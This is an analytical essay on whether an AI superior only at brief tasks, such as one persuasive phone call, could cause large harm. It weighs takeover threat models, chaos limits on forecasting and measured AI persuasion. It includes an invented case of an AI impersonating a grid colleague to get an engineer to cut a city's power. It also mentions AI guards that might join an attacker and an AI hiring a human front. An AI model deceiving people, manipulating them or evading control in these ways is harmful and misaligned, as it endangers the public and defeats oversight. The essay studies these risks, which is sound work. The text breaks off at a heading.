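# Could an AI that outperforms people only over short periods, as in a brief conversation, cause large harms?

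## What the claim says and how to state it so that it can be judged

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system far more able than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online series on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under that definition, the system's advantage could be larger at some tasks than at others. Some writers on AI risk think it would depend heavily on how long a task takes. They expect a superintelligence to beat people easily at things that take minutes or hours, such as persuading someone in one conversation, but to do little or no better than people at plans that run over years. The question is whether such a system could still cause a large harm.

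In an invented case, an AI system telephones the engineer on night duty at a regional electricity company and talks to him for fifteen minutes. It poses as a colleague from the national grid and asks him to disconnect a city. If he agrees, the city loses power within seconds and stays without it until somebody works out what happened and reconnects the lines, say six hours later. In a second case, the same system talks to a voter for fifteen minutes. Her decision has no effect until the election three weeks later, and the government she helps to elect then holds office for four years.

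People often confuse three durations when they call an ability or a danger "short-term": how long the action takes, how long the result takes to appear, and how long the result lasts. For example, someone can burn the only copy of a manuscript in a minute, and the loss is permanent. Similarly, an AI that outperforms people "only over short periods" has an advantage only in quick actions with quick results, but those results can last for any length of time.

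The horizon of an action is the time between the action and its intended result. A fast capability is an ability whose use and result both fall within minutes or hours, like winning over the engineer or breaking into a computer. Winning an election is not a fast capability, even if every conversation in the campaign lasts fifteen minutes, because somebody has to judge weeks ahead which voters will matter and what will still move them on election day. Some systems may have a predictability limit, a time beyond which no forecaster does better than a simple rule of thumb. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that complexity and noise may grow so fast with the horizon that even a superhuman mind gains little in predicting human societies. It also points out that the existence of a limit does not mean humans are anywhere near it.

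Those who expect large harm believe that much in the world depends on single decisions and single people, so an overwhelming advantage for fifteen minutes can be enough. They also believe that a system need not foresee years ahead if it can succeed at each short step and reassess before the next. Those who doubt it believe that the outcomes most worth fearing take years of work among very many people who react to one another, that extra intelligence soon stops helping in such work, and that humans with fast AI tools of their own would keep up. They also doubt that even a very clever speaker could influence a person as much as the feared scenarios require.

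*Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's instalment on Bostrom's sixth chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control: intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing (reaching distant goals against opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Roughly, the AI described in the claim would have social manipulation and hacking but not strategizing, though Bostrom also thinks that an AI strong in one skill might use it to build others. He also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises, and each would change the call to the engineer differently. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. It could think at length about every reply without a noticeable pause, but the engineer would listen no faster, so its throughput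 (how much text a persuader delivers in a given time) would stay near that of a human caller. A collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, could call ten thousand engineers at once. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, and might find an approach that no human caller would think of. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually produce the others.

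The prefix "super" does little by itself to specify how capable or powerful an AI is. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a man to the gap between a man and a mouse, but Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

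*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes persuading people as getting them "to do, believe, or say particular things". Superhuman persuasion, then, means changing beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. A claim that an AI can do this can be judged only if it states how much more effective the AI is, and in what setting.

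Two quantities measure how well a persuader does. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement or behaviour, in percentage points (pp), between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. If 40% of the control group back a proposal and 45% of those who talked with the system do, the effect is 5 pp. Researchers have measured many such effects for AI. The compliance probability is the chance that one particular person does the particular thing the system asks for. An average effect is not enough to determine this probability, because 5 pp could mean that the system persuaded one person in twenty who would have refused anyone else, or that it moved everybody slightly, which was enough to persuade a few who were already wavering. The difference hardly matters for an election, but it matters a great deal for the call to the engineer.

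### Three versions of the claim

"A brief conversation could cause a large harm" can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

In one version of the claim, one person takes a single decisive action, as the engineer does. Judging this version requires knowing how many people hold a post in which one act is enough to cause large harm, and how likely they are to grant an unusual request with serious consequences when they probably have training and instructions against it. Opinion surveys are poor evidence of how likely people are to comply. Records of telephone fraud are better, as are security drills in which testers call staff and try to persuade them to reveal a password.

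In another version, the system influences a great many people slightly, so the average effect is the right measure. An effect of 3 percentage points on a million voters would change the choices of 30,000 people. Whether that is a large harm depends on how close the vote is, how much of the effect lasts until polling day and what the other side's persuaders do in the meantime. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already addresses both versions. As quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), it describes harmful manipulation as the distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". EPD wants the rules to name, among other threats to elections, synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, which are close to the invented call to the voter.

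The remaining version of the claim treats the conversation as the first of many short steps. The engineer gives the caller a password rather than disconnecting anything, the password opens a mailbox, and something in the mailbox makes the next call easier. The probability that someone complies with one drastic request and the average shift in opinion are both weak evidence about this version. Judging it requires evidence on whether a system that keeps outperforming people at short steps, and corrects its course after each one, reaches a particular goal, or whether its steps drift and the people around it notice.

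### The questions in order

A judge can put the same five questions to any such scenario. Each assumes that the answers so far have favoured the system.

1. Can the system reach the target? The target is the person it tries to persuade. He has to pick up the phone, stay on the line, and be the one with his hand on the switch.
2. Does the target comply? This is the compliance probability, and it belongs to a request as much as to a person. The engineer may happily confirm his name and still refuse to touch the switch.
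3. Does the act suffice? Perhaps a disconnection on that scale needs a second engineer's approval, or the city has another supply line.
4. Does the result last if nobody interferes? A change of opinion may fade by itself within weeks. A disconnected city stays dark until somebody does something about it.
5. Can others stop it or undo it? A reversible outcome is one that others can undo, at bearable cost, after they notice it. They may fail to notice in time, or notice and lack the means, or have the means and find the price too high.

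When the system has to persuade many people, the question about compliance is how many of them comply. When it takes many short steps, the judge has to go through the list again for each step, and an outcome that can be reversed after the second step may be irreversible after the tenth.

### Multiplying the answers

Suppose a judge finds no reason to lean either way on any of the five questions about the engineer, and gives the system an even chance on each. (For the last question, that means an even chance that others fail to stop or undo the blackout.) The chance that all five steps succeed is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%, even though no step sounds far-fetched. If each step had a chance of 0.8, which most people would call likely, the chance of all five would still be only 33%.

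People tend to find a scenario more probable when a plausible cause is added, although added detail can't make it more probable. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case of suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the suspension a plausible cause, which made it seem more probable to the forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman warn in particular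 that, when people judge plans, success through a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. Scenarios of AI takeover describe success through such a series of steps, and so do many scenarios in which humans prevent a takeover.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful corrective, but it is easy to get wrong, because each probability must be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. In the electricity company example, suppose that half of all such companies are lax and half are strict, and that each step succeeds with probability 0.9 at a lax company and 0.1 at a strict one. Someone who does not know which kind this company is would be right to give each step, taken alone, a probability of 0.5. Multiplying those figures gives about 3% for the whole chain. But the chain succeeds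 59% of the time at a lax company and about once in 100,000 times at a strict one, which averages to roughly 30%. The 3% figure is too low because each success makes it more likely that the company is lax. Once the call has gone through to the right desk, for example, the chance of the next step is already 0.82.

Retries also raise the chance of success. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance, 23 attempts give about even odds of at least one success, and a hundred give 95%. These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. A hundred calls to one company of unknown type have about a 50% chance of at least one success, barely more than the chance that the company is lax, and this assumes that staff at a strict company don't grow warier as the calls continue. Calls to a hundred different companies are closer to independent, provided the companies don't warn one another.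 Sometimes the system can repeat only one step. If it can ask an unlimited number of engineers, one will almost certainly comply, but the other four steps each still have a 0.5 chance, so the overall chance rises only from 3% to 6%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a real forecast to attack the whole practice. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages with about a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. The estimates for the late stages should have assumed that Trump had already surprised everybody four times, which Yudkowsky thinks people find very hard to imagine. He also argues that there may be several ways to reach a stage,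 making some of the listed steps unnecessary, and that people are reluctant to assign probabilities like 0.95, so anyone who wants a small answer can get one by listing more stages.

He advises never reasoning this way, which seems too strong. One reader replied that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time and did well. Someone can avoid the errors he lists, at least in principle, by asking at each step what the earlier successes imply and which other routes lead to the same outcome.

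*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes an error people can make when counting other routes. Someone who lists many separate ways for a thing to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each will overestimate the total by much more. Ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total is only 10%. This error is harder to catch than Silver's because people who argue this way rarely write down the sum and say only that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

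## How far ahead superior intelligence can plan

Planning requires predicting the consequences of one's actions. If nobody can predict some matter three years ahead, a superintelligence would plan for it about as well as a competent human. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (November 2022) to argue against the fear that an AI with its own goals will take control of the world. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will gain a comparable lead in long-term strategy.

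### Where greater skill pays off

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the finished product on its own merits. Designing a bridge is short-term in this sense because engineers can test the design's stability before anyone builds it. Choosing shares to hold for a week is also short-term. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value ten years from now, requires planning over long periods and among many people. Nobody can judge such a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Short-term goals in this sense can therefore take much longer than the minutes or hours of a fast capability, so someone could accept Barak and Edelman's whole argument and still expect an AI to outplan people over several weeks.

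Barak and Edelman's central claim is about how forecasting error grows with the horizon. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is usually good, and a forecast for next week is worse. At the predictability limit the error stops growing, because anybody can fall back on a rule such as "expect the average for the time of year". Sophisticated forecasters can do much better than others well before the limit, but they lose their lead as the horizon approaches it. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions between those they can answer well with a rule of thumb and those on which even complex statistics do no better than chance. They conclude that AI will have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long.

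They think the way engineers train AI also favours short goals. Suppose a system learns by trial and error, is rewarded only for completing a whole task, and has a 5% chance of running into a dead end at each step. It will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks but only 0.6% of hundred-step tasks, so it almost never finds out what works on the long ones. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied beneath the essay that a system can learn about slow processes from short exercises. Language models, for example, learn a good deal about how the world changes over years by practising to predict the next word. He also thinks most long-range planning consists of short stretches of reasoning about the distant future. If he is right, an AI could write a ten-year plan without having practised ten-year plans, though how well the plan worked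 would still depend on how predictable those years were.

### The contest between two companies

Barak and Edelman think an AI takeover should be imagined as a contest between the AI and humans who have AI tools, though most people imagine unaided humans. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence with long-term goals, people will have AI for short-term work, such as writing software, finding security flaws and simulating the effects of a decision. The superintelligence could use such tools too, so it would beat the humans only if its better long-range planning gave it a decisive advantage.

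Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand the reason and check within months whether the share is rising. An AI chief executive would have a real advantage only if it followed strategies that nobody could explain briefly. A chess program, for example, may give up its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of possible moves can fully explain. The company's board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to calculate that many moves ahead.

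One reader answered that a human chief executive can read perhaps a thousand pages a day of reports that other people have condensed. An AI could read the company's records directly, which the reader estimates is thirty million times as much information. If that information improves executive decisions, the AI has a large advantage. If the human's AI tools analyze it all and she just approves their conclusions, the tools are in effect running her company. Barak replied to similar objections that he doesn't claim humans would be better at the job, only that an AI would not dominate them as chess programs dominate chess players. He added that people choose leaders largely because they trust them, so an AI would have to be far better than a human before anyone put it in charge. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI could hire a human to act as its front.

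The outcome also depends on whether the AI that people use to defend themselves keeps working for them. Christiano expects people to rely on AI to contain other AI, and these guards may join the attacker if they have goals of their own. When Edelman asked whether this meant that the guards would have long-term goals too, Christiano said yes. So the comparison between the two companies supports Barak and Edelman only if people can build capable short-term AI that stays short-term. Barak and Edelman think this is likely, while Christiano thinks it is uncertain.

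### What executives' test scores show

If long-range decisions gain little from intelligence, the people who make them should not need to be exceptionally clever. Barak and Edelman offer evidence for this from Sweden, where the army tested young men's cognitive ability, and a study by Dal Bó and colleagues compared the scores of those who later entered elite occupations. The scores below are averages. The middle column gives the distance above the average for all the men tested, in standard deviations. (About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in a thousand is more than three.)

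| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
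| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Executives and politicians earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, and they do not.

Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that the many kinds of cognitive ability are only loosely correlated, that executives also draw on years of experience, and that companies don't always pick the best candidate. Another reader added that selecting people for several qualities at once lowers their average on each. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is the ability the army tested, and companies pick people who are three standard deviations above average on the combination.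 Those people would average only about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on the test, close to the 0.85 in the table, even though a higher score would always make someone a better executive.

The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. Scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85, and the heads of large companies presumably have to plan further ahead and for more people than the heads of small ones. Another analysis of the same Swedish data, which a reader cited, found that executives' ability rises with their company's assets and with their pay, though not very steeply.

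Edelman agreed that the executives might be the weakest point and said that good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy is very hard to find. Barak maintained that if people were below the level of ability at which returns diminish, the smartest would have a clear advantage as leaders. But the table spans less than one standard deviation, from 0.4 to 1.2, so it provides very little evidence about a mind that differs from these people far more than they differ from one another.

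### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

A better argument for a limit on prediction comes from physics. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what even an unlimited intellect could not predict. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it. Heninger and Johnson answer that nobody knows the starting position exactly, and that in some systems a tiny initial error soon becomes a huge one.

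A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially, meaning that they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. After a time t, the error is

error = initial error × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives

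usable forecast time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms grow very slowly. Making the first measurement ten times as accurate adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast, and making it ten times as accurate again adds only the same amount.

Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified game of pinball, where a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the discs are 5 centimetres apart. If two balls approach a disc side by side, very close together, they hit its curved edge at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2, which is 5. So λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce.

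If a player knows the ball's position to within a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) and can tolerate an error of a centimetre, ten thousand times as large, the formula gives ln 10,000 / ln 5, or about 5.7 bounces. Equipment that measures a thousand times more accurately adds ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces. Heninger also starts from an error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. After 12 bounces this grows to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum physics rules out preparing the ball with an error much smaller than an atom, so a superintelligence would face the same limit of about 12 bounces.

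Weather is the standard real-world example. According to Heninger and Johnson, computer simulations predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder, as one would expect from the formula.

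Heninger and Johnson note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict particular events. For example, an afternoon in Oslo next January will probably be colder than one in July, though nobody can say whether it will rain. They add that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

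Nobody knows λ for an election or a company. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they don't mean "chaotic" in the full mathematical sense when they apply it to human affairs, and chaos is hard to tell from ordinary noise in a system as complex as a market. For such systems, the formula can't give a predictability limit in weeks or years. It can only suggest that, if errors grow in a similar way, better data and more thought will add less foresight than one might expect.

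### Long plans that survive the limit

Kosoy's main objection is that Barak and Edelman apply chaos theory to the wrong kind of system. Pinball is a bounded system, so the ball could eventually be anywhere, and the forecast becomes the same whatever its starting point. But wealth and technology have long kept growing without reaching an equilibrium, and they are still far from any physical limit. A lead in them need not lose its effect over time, as a difference in the ball's starting position does. Kosoy also points out that fast and slow processes run side by side, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do today. A company that wants to own a busy port in twenty years has to judge where trade will grow and which land to buy first, but it doesn't have to forecast individual storms.

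Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is just noise in the long run. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule should predict better over a long horizon. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous argument before she would believe this. They disagree about whether the slow and predictable part of the world is also simple, so that people have already captured most of it. It isn't always simple. Another reader pointed out that astronomers expect the sun to last another seven or eight billion years, a forecast that took nuclear physics rather than a rule of thumb. Unlike voters and competitors, though, the sun does not change its behaviour in response to forecasts.

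Some critics say that if chaos were common and nobody could plan around it, humans couldn't carry out long plans either, yet they build dams and eradicate diseases. A superintelligence would do no better than people only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown that they have, and it would be strange if scientific progress were about to stop.

A different reader accepted that intelligence helps less at long horizons but thought Barak and Edelman had the wrong reason. Barak and Edelman suggest that the best possible forecast takes less skill once the horizon passes the predictability limit, because a rule of thumb is then enough. The reader thought that finding good rules of thumb also takes great skill, and that the marginal benefit of intelligence, meaning how much a forecaster gains by being a little cleverer, peaks at middling horizons. Suppose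 an ordinary forecaster and a brilliant one answer yes-or-no questions that a coin would get right half the time. They are right 97% and 99% of the time about the next hour, 60% and 80% about the next month, and 51% and 53% about a date five years away. The brilliant forecaster's lead grows from 2 points to 20 and then shrinks to 2, though she may still need all her skill to reach 53%.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, makes the same correction. They did more than anyone else cited here to establish that prediction has limits, but they think it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. They reason that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. They think Barak and Edelman have shown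 that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

How much a small gap matters depends on how often the planner can use it. One reader argued that being one step ahead of an opponent is often enough, since an army that could forecast the weather one day further than its enemy might win a war, and a trader who forecasts prices slightly better can make a fortune. In the trader's case, if the invented forecasters each make a thousand separate even-money bets on five-year questions, the one who is right 53% of the time has about a 97% chance of finishing with a profit, compared with about 73% for the one who is right 51% of the time. If each makes a single bet, the brilliant forecaster's advantage is only 2 percentage points. A ten-year plan to take over a country seems closer to the single bet, unless the planner can try many such plans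 without anybody noticing the failures.

### Scripting a person from one remark

Some people who fear superintelligence tell a story in which an AI makes one remark to the person guarding it. The remark slightly changes his tone of voice when he speaks to someone else, and this starts a chain of events, too complex for any human to follow, that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous, though it admits it knows the story only from conversation. At some point, the outcome will depend on something chaotic, and the AI would be guessing from there on.

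The human brain may be chaotic, which would limit how far ahead even a superior intelligence could predict what a person will think. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos at every scale from single nerve cells upwards. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at a retina. At slow rates, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, every other response differed, and above 15 the responses became chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If uncertainty grew that fast during ordinary thought, a brain scan a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds, because a thousand is about ten doublings.

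But ordinary thought may not be like that. AI Impacts reports that researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos or only noise. The neuroscientist Toyoizumi likewise says that chaos in the brain is "still a debate" in an article by the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024). Newer recordings give some support to both sides. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* analysed more than 1,800 nerve cells in people doing a memory task and found robust signs of chaos among them. Wang, in *A week in the life of the human brain*, describes recordings from inside the brains of twenty people as they socialised, slept and used their phones over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, and fluctuated chaotically when their behaviour changed.

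Results like these fit everyday experience. The engineer on night duty will almost certainly pick up the phone when it rings, whatever his nerve cells are doing, but nobody could say which words he will use in the fifth minute. If the chaos reaches from his nerve cells to his decisions, AI Impacts thinks that even a perfect copy of his brain would stop matching him within about a second. An AI could not then run thousands of simulated calls and pick the opening sentence that works. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people in his position tend to behave, as human callers do, though its rules might be much better. Heninger and Johnson draw the modest conclusion that unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone. (Barak and Edelman doubt superhuman persuasion for a more homely reason, the difficulty of talking a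 dog out of its bone.)

### Steering needs less foresight than predicting

Professional pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, although nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces between the discs. Heninger explains that they avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically by catching it with a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. The limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit their score. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made a similar point against the whole argument, saying that intelligence is about pushing events towards an intended result and that passive prediction is only one way to help with that.

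Feedback can keep a bouncing ball under control for longer than a precise launch can. Suppose one player launches the ball to within the width of an atom but can't touch it afterwards. Her error passes one centimetre after about 11 bounces. Another player can place the ball only to within a millimetre, but he can correct its course after every bounce. His error grows to 5 millimetres with each bounce and he brings it back to 1 millimetre, so he can continue for as long as he likes, even though his measurements are ten million times cruder than hers. If he could correct the ball only after every second bounce, the error would reach 25 millimetres and he would lose control.

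According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires the controller to notice the drift and correct it before it grows too large, and to be able to act on whatever is causing it. Engineers meet these conditions in fusion reactors, where fast control systems confine a plasma whose detailed motion nobody could predict for long. The conditions would be extremely hard to meet for complete control of a human brain. AI Impacts thinks this would take more than one correction a second, some of them microscopic and deep inside the brain.

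A caller needs far less than complete control over the engineer. He only has to get the engineer to open a switch, and it doesn't matter what else the engineer thinks or says. The caller can also adjust to the answers he hears. If each exchange takes twenty seconds, a fifteen-minute call gives him 45 chances to adjust. If the engineer hesitates, the caller can offer a reason, and if the engineer doubts it, he can try another. The caller never has to foresee more than the next answer or two, which is well within the range where a superintelligence might far outperform people.

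Feedback would also let a planner steer events over years, beyond the limit of what it can predict, as long as it can keep observing and intervening. Someone trying to steer the weather by seeding clouds, for example, would have to adjust the seeding every day. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore much stronger against a plan fixed at the start than against one that can be revised every week. A long-term AI that revised its plans would still need continued access to people and systems, and each intervention would give others another chance to notice it. Whether a lead in fast capabilities would be enough to keep that access is a separate question from how far ahead anyone can predict.

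The system gets feedback from the voter only while they are talking. After the call, she spends three weeks talking to friends, reading the news and perhaps hearing from the other side's persuaders, and the system can't respond to any of it unless it calls her again. It might still predict fairly well how many of a million such voters will stay persuaded, since averages can be predictable even when individual behavior isn't. But it can't choose its words precisely enough to make this one voter do a particular thing in November. The system doesn't have to plan that far ahead with the engineer, because he disconnects the city, or refuses to, while he is still on the line.

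## What one conversation with an AI has been measured to do

Experiments can measure how well AI systems already persuade people in a single conversation, because the result appears within minutes. Most use typed text, and most are about political opinions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A volunteer first rates how far she agrees with a statement, for example that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to a persuasion group, where her partner spends several minutes arguing for the statement, or a control group, where her partner chats about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 54 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 54 minus 41, or 13 percentage points. Comparing the groups removes changes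 that would have happened without the persuasion, since people's answers change a little when they hear the same question twice.

The percentage points in this example are points on the rating scale. In other experiments, 13 pp means that the share of people who support something, or who signed something, is 13 points higher. A volunteer who moves 13 points on the rating scale has not necessarily changed sides. One who moves from 45 to 58 has, but one who moves from 10 to 23 still disagrees with the statement.

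People can also give a rating without having to act on it. Someone whose rating of nuclear power moves from 45 to 58 may never vote or spend money differently, and she may have changed her rating partly to please the researchers. To find out what people do after a conversation, researchers have to offer them a real choice and record what they choose.

### From single messages to conversations

In many early experiments, people read one short text and never talked to the AI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research group Forethought, summarises this work. In a 2024 test by the AI company Anthropic, arguments written by its model Claude 3 were about as persuasive as those written by people. A later analysis of seven studies found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

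In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Linch reports that belief fell by 20% and that the reduction lasted at least two months. No human attempted the same task, so the experiment can't show whether a patient, well-informed person would have done as well.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had adults in Britain either read a 200-word message by an AI or talk with the same AI for about nine minutes. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. They then tested what made a chatbot persuasive by giving each model one of eight instructions at random, across 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 conversations. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 percentage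 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an issue in the listener's moral terms and drawing out their own experiences, were less effective than that simple instruction. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than half a percentage point.

The AIs seemed to persuade people by making many factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because another model was no more persuasive when explicitly told to invent information.

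*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), an independent check by a team at Yale, compared chatbots with a campaign video on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper, in-state tuition at American state colleges. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so the result compares two campaign methods that were not matched in length.

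### The contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave skilled people a fairer chance against AI. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets, the people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, each target rated one of ten British policy proposals and then exchanged messages with a person or one of several leading AI models, without being told which. Targets could leave after the second exchange, but half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

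Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel, and others were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. There were also debaters, who could choose the issues they expected to argue best. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The top performers among the experts could win up to £1,000.

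| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Knew the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

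The coaching used the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against it, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the target, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. (The first four leads in the table use AI's average across three experiments. Within each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after.)

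Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, which could reveal a few exceptional people who beat the AI without raising their group's average much. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were nominally better than the AI's by the usual statistical test, but chance alone should have produced about 16.

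Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

Current AI therefore seems to have achieved superhuman persuasion in one setting, typed conversations with strangers about public policy, where it beat the human persuaders by 4 to 6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they recruited. The conditions also suited the AI in some ways. The humans had to compose every message on the spot, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and didn't let them type while the target was replying.

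### Why the AI won

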